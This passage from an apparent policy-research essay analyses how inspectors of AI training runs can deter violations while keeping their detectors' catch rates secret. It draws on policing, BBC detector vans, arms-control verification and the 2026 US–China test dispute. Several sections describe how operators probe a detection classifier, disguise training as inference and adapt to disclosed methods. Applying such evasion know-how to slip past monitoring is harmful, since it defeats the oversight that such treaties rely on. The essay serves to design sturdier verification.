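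Across all the stations assigned checkpoints, whether rotating or fixed, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. (This is according to the paper's tables; its abstract gives these as the results for rotating checkpoints.) With rotating checkpoints alone, accidents fell by 29% and deaths by 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either, though the difference between the two kinds was statistically significant only for accidents. The more often police checked at a fixed location, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night. This did not happen at rotating locations, presumably because drivers had no obviously safe road to switch to.

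Duflo and colleagues treat the drivers as facing a bandit problem, like a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown odds who must decide whether to stay with the machine that has paid best so far or try another to learn more about it. Each time people drive drunk, they also learn something about whether the police are checking. The researchers estimate that drivers at first expected the crackdown to last about three days, and that a single checkpoint on the main road was enough to convince them that police were there in force. Drivers also feared being stopped so much that few wanted to find out whether the police had left. As a result, the fall in accidents around rotating checkpoints lasted for at least 90 days after the checks ended.

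The simulations in the same paper suggest that surprise matters less once drivers have an accurate idea of what the police can and will do. Given what drivers believed at the time, the best campaign would have lasted 82 days, with only 35% of its checkpoints on the most popular road. If such campaigns were routine and drivers had learned roughly what to expect, the best campaign would last 21 days, with 75% of its checkpoints on that road, and announcing its start would be enough to stop drunk driving for the duration.

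### How long a scare lasts

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman had proposed something similar in 1990, after reviewing 18 police crackdowns. Fifteen of them reduced offending at first, but in most of the longer ones the effect faded, sometimes while the police were still there in force, partly because offenders gradually learned that the risk of getting caught was lower than they had feared. In five cases with follow-up data, some of the effect remained after the crackdown ended, and in two of these it lasted longer than the crackdown had. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move from place to place, ending before offenders learn the real odds. According to *Using Crackdowns Constructively*, he saw this as a kind of bluffing because it makes enforcement seem more widespread than it is.

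Later experiments give conflicting results on how much deterrence remains after the police leave. Barnes, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, randomly reassigned patrols among 15 high-crime places every day for 248 days. The effect of a patrol lasted four days, after which offences rose to 66% above the level in patrolled places. In *Testing Hot Spots Police Patrols Against No-Treatment Controls*, officers made 15-minute visits four times a day to 57 randomly chosen London Underground platforms. Calls to the police fell by 21%, almost entirely at times when no officer was on the platform. In Philadelphia, however, *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) found that the effect of patrols decayed on beats walked for 22 weeks but not on those walked for 12, and that neither group had any lasting benefit afterwards.

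An AI inspector could copy the idea by sending its most expensive equipment to one data centre after another for short periods. An after-effect of four days would be little use against a training run that takes weeks. It might last longer if operators could not tell when the equipment had left, whereas a shoplifter can usually tell when a police officer has gone.

### What a classifier's verdicts give away

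Probing is better suited to finding out whether a classifier is strong than to finding out how it works. In the running example, one probe removes on average about half of the inspectee's uncertainty, measured as entropy, about which of the two detectors it faces. Finding out how a classifier works is harder because each probe gives at most a yes or a no. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely designs takes at least ten probes, even if every result is reliable. Real detectors sometimes miss what they were built to catch, so more may be needed. An operator that risks a penalty with each probe will not want to make many.

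Each test also tells the operator little. If the inspector does not respond to a particular run, the operator learns at most that the classifier missed that run, on those chips, at that day's cut-off. It does not learn which feature of the signal mattered, or whether a run ten times as large would also go undetected. The inspector can reveal even less by never releasing the classifier's score and by combining several detection methods before it acts, so that the operator cannot tell which method caught or missed the probe. An operator wrongly flagged as a violator then cannot tell what caused the flag either.

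These limits protect the features better than they protect the catch rate. That is fortunate, because an evader who knows the features can do much more damage, as Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case showed. But a government can learn the features without probing the real detector, either by stealing the design or by testing its own copy in private, where it risks no penalty. It would still not know whether the copy resembles the original, and a single probe of the real detector may help a great deal in finding out.

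## When is silence about capability read as a bluff?

An inspectee can also learn from the inspector's silence, without testing anything. Suppose an inspector can prove its catch rate at no cost and without helping violators. In the running example, an inspectee that infers nothing from silence puts the detection probability at 0.58. An inspector with the strong detector will publish, because doing so raises the estimate to 0.9, which deters inspectees with higher thresholds and lets the inspector inspect less often. An inspectee that understands this will conclude that a silent inspector has the weak detector, and will violate.

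Economists call this the unravelling argument. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out around 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. It also works with many grades of detector. Suppose catch rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% are equally likely. If every inspector kept quiet, inspectees would assume the average, 50%, so inspectors with the 90% and 70% detectors publish their rates. The other three average 30%, so the inspector with the 50% detector publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, so the inspector with the 30% detector also publishes, and only the 10% rate stays secret.

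The argument assumes that the inspector knows its own catch rate and that the inspectee knows the inspector could have proved it. Silence is weaker evidence of a low catch rate if a law forbids disclosure, or if nobody has found a convincing way to test the detector. In the running example, silence still deters as long as at least two thirds of strong inspectors would also stay silent, because the inspectee then thinks a silent inspector is at least as likely to be strong as weak.

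### When proof helps the violator

Disclosure can also make a detector worse. Suppose an inspector can prove its strength only by showing how the detector works, and violators then adapt their disguises until the strong detector catches 40% of violations instead of 90%. That is below the 0.5 threshold, so the inspectee would violate after the disclosure. If the inspector says nothing, the inspectee still puts the detection probability at 0.58 and complies. The strong inspector therefore stays silent, as the weak one does, and the pooling equilibrium remains.

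If adaptation lowers the catch rate only to 70%, the strong inspector does better by disclosing. The inspectee still complies, and the inspector needs to inspect only 71% of the time to deter it, compared with 86% under silence. Disclosure also deters other inspectees with thresholds between 0.58 and 0.7. But silence now reveals that an inspector is weak, so it no longer deters anyone with a threshold above 0.1. The strong inspector also catches fewer of the violators it fails to deter.

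Disclosure therefore deters better than silence only if the catch rate after disclosure is higher than the rate inspectees would assume under silence. A sceptical inspectee, with a prior of 0.3, assumes only 34%. A strong inspector facing many such inspectees might disclose even if its catch rate then fell to 40%, since that would deter those with thresholds between 34% and 40%.

Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. If inspectees take silence as a sign of weakness, they assume that a silent inspector catches only 10% of violations, even if it is strong. Disclosure lowers a strong inspector's catch rate to 40%, but that still deters more than an assumed 10%, so strong inspectors disclose. Only weak ones then stay silent, which makes the suspicion correct. If the prior probability that an inspector is strong is 0.6 and the catch rate after disclosure is between 10% and 58%, either universal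 silence or disclosure by strong inspectors can last. A treaty body that wants silence to be uninformative should therefore adopt a no-comment rule before it knows how good its detector is.

### Secret weapons that impress nobody

Armed forces face the same choice with weapons and sensors that work only while an enemy doesn't understand them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, introduce the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone. Green and Long later argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states sometimes have reason to reveal such capabilities during a long peacetime rivalry, although earlier scholars had mostly concluded that they do not.

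Green and Long expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if the state could duplicate it, and if the state doubts that the adversary could counter it. The second condition corresponds to how far the catch rate falls after disclosure. Duplication presumably helps because a countermeasure against one version leaves the state with another. Suppose the strong detector's catch rate falls to 40% once violators understand it, but the inspector has a second, secret detector that catches half of all violations and has unrelated weaknesses. Together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, so the inspector can disclose the first one and still catch most violations.

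Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes how the Soviet navy adapted. Its early missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to sail fairly close to the United States. Improvements in Western submarine-hunting later gave them a reason to stay near home, where their own aircraft and ships could protect them, and longer-range missiles let them do so. The Soviet navy needed new missiles to adapt, but a data centre operator might need only new software, so an inspector that reveals its detector's features should expect a faster response.

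Holmes suggests that a state can reveal what it can do while hiding the technical details. He also notes that American warships looked less powerful than Soviet ones, despite having far better technology, because they stored their missiles inside the hull while Soviet ships carried missiles and guns in plain view on deck. Even specialists could misjudge such weapons in peacetime, because nobody was using them in battle.

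Disclosure may do harm beyond prompting countermeasures. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that technology spreads. If a treaty inspector published a way to read a chip's activity from its power supply, spies might also find it useful.

### Television detector vans

British households need a licence, now £180 a year, to watch live television or programmes on BBC iPlayer. The BBC enforces this through contractors under the name TV Licensing. It sends letters to addresses without a licence, then officers, and as a last resort a van that is supposed to detect whether someone in the home is watching. For years the BBC has refused to publish how many vans it has or how well they work.

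The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees Britain's freedom-of-information law, has mostly supported the BBC. The law lets public bodies withhold information if releasing it would be likely to hinder law enforcement. In May 2008, the ICO's *BBC* (2008) applied this exemption to the use and effectiveness of the vans. That October, the ICO's second *BBC* decision (2008) applied it to the number of detection devices, their technical specification and how often the BBC used them. According to TV Licensing Blog's *Surveillance Regulator* (2024), written by campaigners against the BBC's enforcement methods, the BBC argued that figures on the number and use of the devices would change how effective the public thought they were. It believed that a significant number of people would stop paying if the deterrent effect disappeared.

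The ICO accepted the same reasoning about the number of working vans in its *Decision notice* (2013). The BBC gave it evidence that people who object to the fee share advice online about avoiding detection. In a *BBC* decision of March 2010, the ICO had let the BBC withhold the number of search warrants it obtained. A tribunal dismissed the appeal because the figure would help evaders estimate their chances of getting caught, and the ICO also relied on that ruling in 2013. But in October 2010, another *BBC* decision by the ICO (2010) required the BBC to name the courts where it had applied for warrants.

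First-tier Tribunal (2012) went further and let the BBC refuse to disclose whether it tried to detect unlicensed internet viewing at all. The man who requested the information was not seeking details of the methods. He argued that the BBC would damage its credibility by refusing to discuss how it would enforce the licence fee as more people watched online. After reading confidential evidence that he was not allowed to see, the tribunal ruled against him unanimously, on the grounds that "uncertainty itself encourages compliance".

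Stopping violators from adapting is a good reason to hide how a detector van works, but a weaker reason to hide how many vans there are. Knowing that the BBC has ten vans, for example, does not help anyone hide a television from them. In the 2013 case, the BBC answered a question about its equipment but withheld the number of working vans. If the number were higher than people assumed, publishing it should strengthen the deterrent, so an evader could reasonably infer from the BBC's silence that the number is low. The BBC's best reply would be that evaders are ambiguity-averse, so an unknown number deters them more than a known one. The ICO and the tribunal accepted something close to that argument, although the laboratory evidence for it is mixed.

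Some people took the silence for a bluff. The Register (2008), a technology news site, reported the October 2008 decision with a joke about seeing a detector van pulled by a unicorn. A Techdirt writer, in *BBC's Magic TV Detector Vans Kept Secret*, thought the BBC's explanation alone was enough to destroy public belief in the vans, and guessed that they were empty.

The best official evidence that the vans work comes from the public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office (2016). BBC staff showed its auditors in controlled conditions that they could detect viewing on devices other than televisions, and the auditors were confident that the BBC could do this for a range of devices. The auditors did not publish the catch rate, the number of trials, or whether the BBC's staff knew in advance which devices were in use. The demonstration makes it unlikely that the vans were empty, but it doesn't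 show that they would catch most evaders on an ordinary street. Seven weeks later, in ICO's *BBC* (2016), the Information Commissioner let the BBC keep its online detection capabilities secret from the public.

In July 2022 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which supervises official surveillance, gave a less favourable assessment. TV Licensing Blog obtained its report from the BBC and quotes it as finding that only a small number of deployments led to further enforcement, such as a search. The inspectors thought the equipment might not be keeping up with changes in how people watch television. But few successes do not necessarily mean a low catch rate. The BBC was using detection only on households that had barred its officers from approaching the door, some of them linked to protest groups. If only one in ten of those households was watching illegally, even a perfect detector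 would find nothing at the other nine.

The BBC confirmed in 2011 that it had never used detection evidence in court, according to TV Licensing Blog's *BBC Confirm Detector Vans Never Used in Court* (2011). Up to then, therefore, the courts had not tested its detection equipment in a prosecution.

It is also unclear how much the secrecy protects, since other published figures already let an evader make a rough estimate. BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026) puts evasion at 11.93% and the lost income at about £525 million for the year to March 2026. At that year's price of £174.50, this is about three million unpaid licences. The courts convicted 16,489 people in 2025, or about one for every 180 unpaid licences. Even if every offender got the maximum fine of £1,000, the deterrence threshold would be about 15%, far above that rate. (Many evaders whom the BBC catches buy a licence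 instead of going to court, so the chance of getting caught is higher than the chance of a conviction.)

Most households that need a licence still buy one, so, like the Uruguayan firms, they seem to be doing something other than weighing their chance of being caught against the penalty. Some may fear the vans, while others may want to support the BBC or obey the law. The BBC told its auditors that it has no single measure of the return on its work against evasion, and that any such measure would miss the deterrent effect. It could learn more by sending randomly chosen households letters with true figures about detection, as Uruguay did with audits, and comparing how many of them buy a licence with how many other households do.

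The secrecy continues. In July 2026, ICO's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* (2026) upheld the BBC's redactions to documents about households that bar its officers.

### Proving a catch rate in a blind trial

The BBC's demonstration to its auditors suggests how an inspector could prove that it can detect violations without explaining its methods. Under an AI treaty, neutral experts could set up chips that the inspector has never used and run 100 sessions on them. The chips would train a model in 20 sessions, with the training disguised as inference, and would only run a model in the other 80. The experts would put the sessions in random order and keep the list of which ones involved training to themselves. The inspector's staff would record the signals with their own sealed equipment and give a verdict on each session, which the experts would compare with the list.

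The 80 innocent sessions are necessary because a detector that always raises an alarm would catch all 20 training runs. The experts therefore need to limit false alarms as well as set a minimum number of catches. Suppose the detector must catch at least 15 of the 20 runs. A detector that catches 90% of violations would pass about 99% of the time, while one that catches half would pass only 2% of the time. When g = L, the deterrence threshold is one half, so passing is strong evidence that the catch rate is above it, at least for disguises like those in the trial.

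The inspector must announce each trial in advance. Otherwise, it could hold ten trials in private and publish only the best result, which would give a detector that catches half of violations a 19% chance of passing at least once. The inspectee also needs to know that the detector tested is the one in use. The inspector could give the experts a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program but does not reveal what it does. The experts could later check the installed detectors against this fingerprint.

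The hardest part of the trial is choosing the disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did far worse in its hardest case than overall, so a trial with easy disguises would prove little. The experts could ask the states under inspection to supply disguised runs, since those states have the most reason to doubt the detector. But a state that plans to cheat will save its best disguise for later, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high for the violator who matters most.

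Publishing every verdict from a trial would also show each state which of its disguises had worked, without the risk of a penalty that comes with probing. The experts should therefore mix disguises from several sources and publish only the total, or only whether the detector passed. A total between 0 and 20 carries at most 4.4 bits and a pass or fail at most one, while 100 separate verdicts could carry up to 100. Totals can still reveal something over several trials. If the experts change one disguise between two trials and the total falls by one, its author has a clue about whether it worked.

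The inspection can also leak information physically, since anyone present can see what equipment the inspector brings, where it attaches the sensors and how long it takes to reach a verdict. The experts learn a good deal too, and a government could bribe them or hack their devices. The inspector can reduce these risks by using only sensors that the treaty already makes public and keeping the analysis on its own sealed computer.

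If a trial leaks little, the strong detector might still catch 85% of violations afterwards instead of 40%. A strong inspector then has good reason to hold a trial, and the unravelling argument applies again. Once a trusted trial exists, a silent inspector can no longer claim that proving its capability would ruin its detector. Weak inspectors would lose from this, so an inspector that suspects its detector is weak may oppose setting up trials.

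An inspector that cannot risk a trial could instead publish a detector's record after retiring it. Rabinovich and colleagues imagine something similar in their wildlife example, where a ranger's actions go into a log that anyone can check afterwards. Publishing a retired detector's record does the inspector little harm unless the new detector has the same weaknesses. But the old record is only indirect evidence about the new detector.

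### After a public miss

An inspector can keep its catch rate secret and still lose its deterrent if people learn that it missed a violation. A whistleblower might reveal a secret training run, or the violator might release a model that it could not have built legally. In the running example, one such miss lowers the average detection probability from 0.58 to 0.21, just as an unpunished probe does, but every inspectee learns of the miss at once, without taking any risk.

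Public catches can restore deterrence after a public miss. Each public catch multiplies the odds that the detector is strong by nine, and each public miss divides them by nine. The odds start at 1.5 to 1, and the inspectee complies as long as they are at least even, so the inspector needs at least as many public catches as public misses. But an inspector whose silence has deterred everyone has no catches, so its first public miss ends the deterrence.

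A successful trial gives an inspector more room for error. If it leaves inspectees 95% sure that the detector is strong, they will still be about 68% sure after one public miss. The average detection probability is then 0.64, and they continue to comply. A second miss lowers that probability to about 0.25.

A missed violation does the least harm to an inspector that has convincingly shown its catch rate to be, say, 70%. Inspectees already expect it to miss three violations in ten, so they learn almost nothing from a single miss. But an inspector that has encouraged inspectees to think it catches everything has to hide its failures, including from the outside engineers who could help fix them.

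## Can an inspector accuse without showing how it knows?

In the calculations so far, every violator that the inspector caught suffered the full penalty, L. But a violator loses nothing by being caught unless somebody acts on the finding. Iklé (1960) made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, which he wrote at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when the debate on arms control was largely about how to detect violations. He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the position it would have had without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in 1961.

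These consequences depend on convincing different people. World opinion turns against a violator only if foreigners believe the accusation. The injured country can take the other measures by itself, so it has to convince only its own leaders, and perhaps its parliament and voters. An international inspector has no army or economy of its own, so it relies on member states to impose every serious penalty and has to convince them first.

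### Detection times persuasion

Let d be the detection probability and c the chance that an accusation convinces those who would impose the penalty. If an unconvincing accusation costs the violator nothing, violating has an expected payoff of

(1 − dc)g − dcL,

and the inspectee complies when dc is at least g/(g + L). The deterrence threshold is the same as before, but the inspector now has to reach it with the product of two probabilities.

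Suppose g = L, so the threshold is 0.5. The inspector has a secret method that catches 80% of violations, but because the inspector can't explain how it knows, its accusations convince member states only half the time. The chance that a violation leads to a penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is below the threshold, so violating is worthwhile. A published method might catch only 60% of violations, because violators adapt to it, but accusations based on it might convince member states 90% of the time. The chance of a penalty is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the inspectee complies.

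Keeping the detection probability secret also makes persuasion more important. In the running example, the inspectee estimates that probability at 58%, so secrecy deters it only if it expects at least 86% of accusations to succeed. If the inspector had proved that its detector catches 90% of violations, 56% would be enough.

An inspector can sometimes avoid the choice by using the secret method only to decide where to look. Suppose the secret method still catches 80% of violations. After each alarm, the inspector sends a team that uses open methods and confirms three quarters of the real violations. If the team's findings convince member states 90% of the time, the chance of a penalty is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54, the same as with the published method. The BBC seems to have used its detection equipment in a similar way. However, the team has to be allowed in and arrive before the violator can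 remove the evidence.

A country that can punish a violator alone needs less agreement from others. Suppose its own response accounts for 60% of what the violator stands to lose, including the forfeited gain, and other countries impose the rest if they believe the accusation. With the secret method, the violator's average loss is 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.64 of the full loss, which is enough to deter it. A great power can therefore rely on secret evidence more safely than a treaty body can.

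### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

A dispute that began in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to convince others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, and China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs more than 300 monitoring stations worldwide. But it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*).

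On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had hidden the tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. He quoted Iklé on the importance of consequences, but gave no evidence for his claims.

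The head of the CTBTO replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). He said the network had not detected any event on that date consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect such explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT.

China's disarmament ambassador did not directly address the charge at first, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. In an interview five days later, another Chinese ambassador cited Floyd's statement as proof that the charge was "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

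On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, released the event's time and its magnitude, 2.75. Floyd (2026) confirmed that day that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said that this data alone was not enough to determine their cause with confidence. On 23 February, Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" at China's Lop Nur test site (Associated Press, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the region but could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026).

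These details came from a station in the international network, so the United States could release them without exposing a secret method. They were more about whether there had been an explosion than whether it was nuclear. If American intelligence has better evidence on whether it was nuclear, the government has kept it secret. In April, Yeaw (2026) repeated the accusation in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* without adding evidence.

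According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by 17 February. Yeaw himself acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected that the non-aligned countries, a large group outside the main alliances, would certainly not criticise China based on American claims.

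The United States stood to benefit from being believed, so it needed stronger evidence than a neutral government would. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered the resumption of nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno presented the Chinese tests as an explanation of that order. China also had an interest in denying the charge, and its denial rested on a weak argument. A network that can reliably identify explosions only above 500 tonnes would probably miss a smaller or muffled one, so its failure to identify a test is little evidence that none took place. Outsiders can assess China's argument because the CTBTO publishes this limit.

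The 500-tonne figure is also cautious, the kind of minimum an inspector might publish to deter violations. Liang cites experts who think that recordings of past explosions could let the network detect new ones as small as a few tons at known test sites. Detection at that level is less useful if nobody can say what caused the signal. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told diplomats that the monitoring stations were never meant to work alone. The treaty also provides for consultations and on-site inspections to settle disputes over smaller events, but only once it is in force.

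Without those procedures, the two governments have had to negotiate. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported quiet talks about China's arsenal, amid American doubts that China was complying with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). By October the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Visits might make future accusations easier to prove or disprove, but they may reveal little about an event six years ago.

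### Why a better detector can leave more doubt

How far an alarm should convince anyone depends on three numbers: p, how likely a violation seemed beforehand; h, the chance of an alarm if there is a violation; and f, the chance of an alarm if there is none. By Bayes' rule,

P(violation | alarm) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a neutral government thinks there is a 10% chance that the accused state is violating the treaty. If the government knows that the detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant operators, an alarm raises its estimate to 82%. If the inspector keeps the false-alarm rate secret and the government guesses 20%, the same alarm raises the estimate to only 31%. An inspector that wants others to believe its alarms therefore has to prove both its false-alarm rate and its catch rate, which a blind trial can establish.

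Deterrence can make an alarm less convincing. If the government trusts the detector to deter cheating so well that it sees only a 1% chance of a violation, it will reasonably suspect that an alarm is false. Even though it knows that the false-alarm rate is just 2%, the alarm raises its estimate of the chance of a violation to only 29%.

O'Neill (1991) models this effect in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. "Ambiguous" evidence here leaves the inspector unsure whether a violation took place, rather than unsure of the odds of detection. In the model, an inspectee decides whether to violate. The inspector, who does not know how much the inspectee would gain, sees an imperfect alarm and decides whether to accuse. A false accusation wastes a working treaty, so the inspector accuses only if it is sure enough that a violation took place. O'Neill then compares two detectors.

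| | Original detector | Improved detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if there is none | 20% | 10% |
| How often the inspectee violates | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 63% | 50% |

The improved detector is better in both respects and prevents most violations. But an alarm leaves the inspector less sure that a violation took place, because the inspector has good reason to expect few violations. With the payoffs in O'Neill's example, an inspector that is 50% sure is indifferent between accusing and staying quiet, and it accuses after about 62% of alarms. The detector catches 76% of violations, but only 47% of all violations lead to an accusation.

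The inspector cannot remove this gap by accusing after every alarm. The inspectee would then violate less, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, and the inspector would no longer want to accuse. O'Neill rules out a binding promise to accuse because a sensible government would not keep it unless something forced it to.

Better detectors can even lead to more violations. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improvement raises the chance of catching a violation from 44% to 46% and halves false alarms from 20% to 10%. The inspector responds by accusing more cautiously, so the chance that it accuses a compliant inspectee falls from 24% to 10%. The chance that it accuses a violator also falls slightly, and violations rise from 12.5% to 14.3%. Fewer false accusations give the inspectee more reason to comply, but here the inspector's caution has a larger effect. Both sides still prefer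 the improved detector.

O'Neill was responding to officials in the Reagan administration who wanted verification to leave as little doubt as possible. In 1987 the administration listed twelve violations or likely violations by the Soviet Union, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours arms control treaties, answered each charge. O'Neill counts six disputes that were purely about the facts and only one charge that both the administration and the association accepted as a clear violation. He points out that two groups can reasonably disagree about the same evidence if they started with different views of the Soviet Union. The same difficulty applies to the American accusation against China, which has a larger and more divided audience.

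### Committing to accuse

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, makes the opposite assumption about commitment. In his model, the inspector sets a threshold in advance and must challenge the inspectee whenever a reading, such as the measured size of a nuclear test, exceeds it. A stricter threshold catches more violations but also produces more false challenges. If the inspector can deter the inspectee, its best threshold is just strict enough to make complying worthwhile. Like Maschler's inspector, the inspector must then stick to what it announced, even though every challenge to a compliant inspectee is a mistake.

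If the threshold is even slightly too lenient, however, the inspectee violates and the inspector loses most of what the treaty was worth to it. An inspector with only a rough idea of the inspectee's gains should therefore make the threshold stricter than the calculated value.

The inspector may also not know what kind of partner it has. Weissenberger considers three kinds: one that always complies, one that always violates, and one that violates unless deterred. Suppose the inspector is sure that its partner is not the kind that always violates. Suppose also that a working treaty is worth 1 to the inspector, an undetected violation 0, and a false challenge to a compliant partner 0.5. If a threshold strict enough to deter violations produces false challenges 20% of the time, the inspector loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average by verifying. Without verification, it loses 1 if the partner violates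 unless deterred. It should therefore verify only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its partner is of this kind.

Weissenberger's inspector can also give up on deterrence and set a looser threshold that reflects how likely it thinks a violation is. This is its best choice when the partner is unlikely enough to need deterring. In his analysis without incorrigible violators, abandoning verification altogether is strictly best only if a challenge does nothing to limit the damage from a violation. This fits Iklé's point that detection is worthwhile only if the inspector can do something about what it detects.

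Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that better verification technology is used less often, partly because a method with a higher catch rate reaches the deterrence threshold with fewer inspections. Doubt about the inspector's accusations can cancel this saving. With a threshold of 0.5, an inspector whose method catches 90% of violations has to inspect 56% of the time if all its accusations are believed, but 79% of the time if only 70% are. If only half are believed, it cannot deter violations however often it inspects.

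The problem becomes harder when several parties might be guilty. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender, such as the target of a cyberattack, that has to work out who attacked it and wants to retaliate only against the culprit. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they become more aggressive too. An AI inspector could face this problem if a model appeared that only an illegal training run could have produced and several governments had the chips to train it.

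Baliga and his co-authors find that some improvements in attribution, including fewer false alarms, strengthen deterrence, while others, such as seeking too much certainty, weaken it. Suppose an inspector accuses whenever it is at least 70% sure, and an alarm makes it 75% sure, so it accuses after every alarm. It then adds a second test, which confirms half of the alarms. The inspector is 95% sure after a confirmed alarm and 55% sure after an unconfirmed one, so it now accuses only when the alarm is confirmed. It accuses far fewer innocent parties, but also only 63% of the violators that the alarm catches, instead of all of them. If the alarm catches 70% of violations, the chance that a violation leads to an accusation falls from 70% to 44%, below the threshold of 0.5.

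The inspector could avoid this by committing in advance to act on unconfirmed alarms, perhaps with a smaller penalty or a compulsory on-site inspection. An inspection would be easier to defend than a penalty, since member states would only have to agree that the alarm is worth checking.

### Giving the evidence to a trusted body

A state that cannot publish its evidence may be able to show it to someone others trust. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal other states' violations but fear exposing their intelligence sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can analyse the evidence and act on it without sharing it widely.

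Carnegie and Carson's main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Using data on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall in undeclared facilities is the result that matters for deterrence, but the agency's precautions may not explain all of it, because many other things affect whether a government builds a secret nuclear plant.

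In the earlier calculation, a trusted body raises c, the chance that an accusation convinces, without lowering d, the chance of detection. Suppose a state's secret method catches 80% of violations, and accusations backed by the agency convince member states 90% of the time. If the state hands over every case, the chance of a penalty is 0.72, compared with 0.40 if it makes the accusations itself. If it withholds some cases for fear of leaks, it must hand over more than about 69% of what it finds to keep that chance above 0.5. A single serious leak could lead the state to withhold many more cases.

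Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, but sees risks for both the agency and the state that supplies the evidence. The state can pass on evidence about its rivals and withhold evidence about its friends. Carnegie and Carson also note that secrecy gives states a subtle form of leverage and conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness. An agency that seems to work for one country's intelligence service will lose the trust that made its verdicts convincing. It can reduce this risk by collecting some evidence itself and using it to check what states supply.

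An inspector may also have reasons to keep a violation quiet other than protecting its detection method. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making the violations look more threatening to everyone else. They expect enforcers who understand this to publicise violations selectively. Under an AI treaty, a government that learned of a rival's secret training run might start its own before anyone had punished the rival. An inspector could raise a minor violation in private and give the state a chance to stop, but the other members couldn't tell whether the inspector had punished the violation or ignored it.

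The accused state will object that it cannot answer evidence it has not seen. A tribunal ruled against the man who questioned the BBC's methods partly on confidential evidence, though he at least faced a court with authority over both sides. A treaty body could show the accused operator the raw readings from its own data centre, taken by sensors the treaty already makes public, and keep only the analysis secret. The operator could then offer an innocent explanation, such as a permitted computation that resembles training. But it would also learn which of its runs had raised the alarm, and a guilty operator could use that to improve its disguise.

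## What does secrecy cost those who comply?

A secret detector can harm even an operator that has broken no rules. The operator cannot tell which permitted activities might set off an alarm, so it may give up useful work to be safe. This problem has received the most attention in bank supervision, where regulators have tried both secrecy and publication.

In a bank stress test, a regulator calculates how much a bank would lose in an imagined severe recession. If the loss would leave the bank with too little capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), the bank has to hold more capital or take fewer risks.

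If a regulator keeps its model secret, a bank may fail the test despite careful preparation, and banks have complained about this for years. Disclosing the model, however, would let banks take on more of the risks that it underestimates.

### Gaming and over-caution

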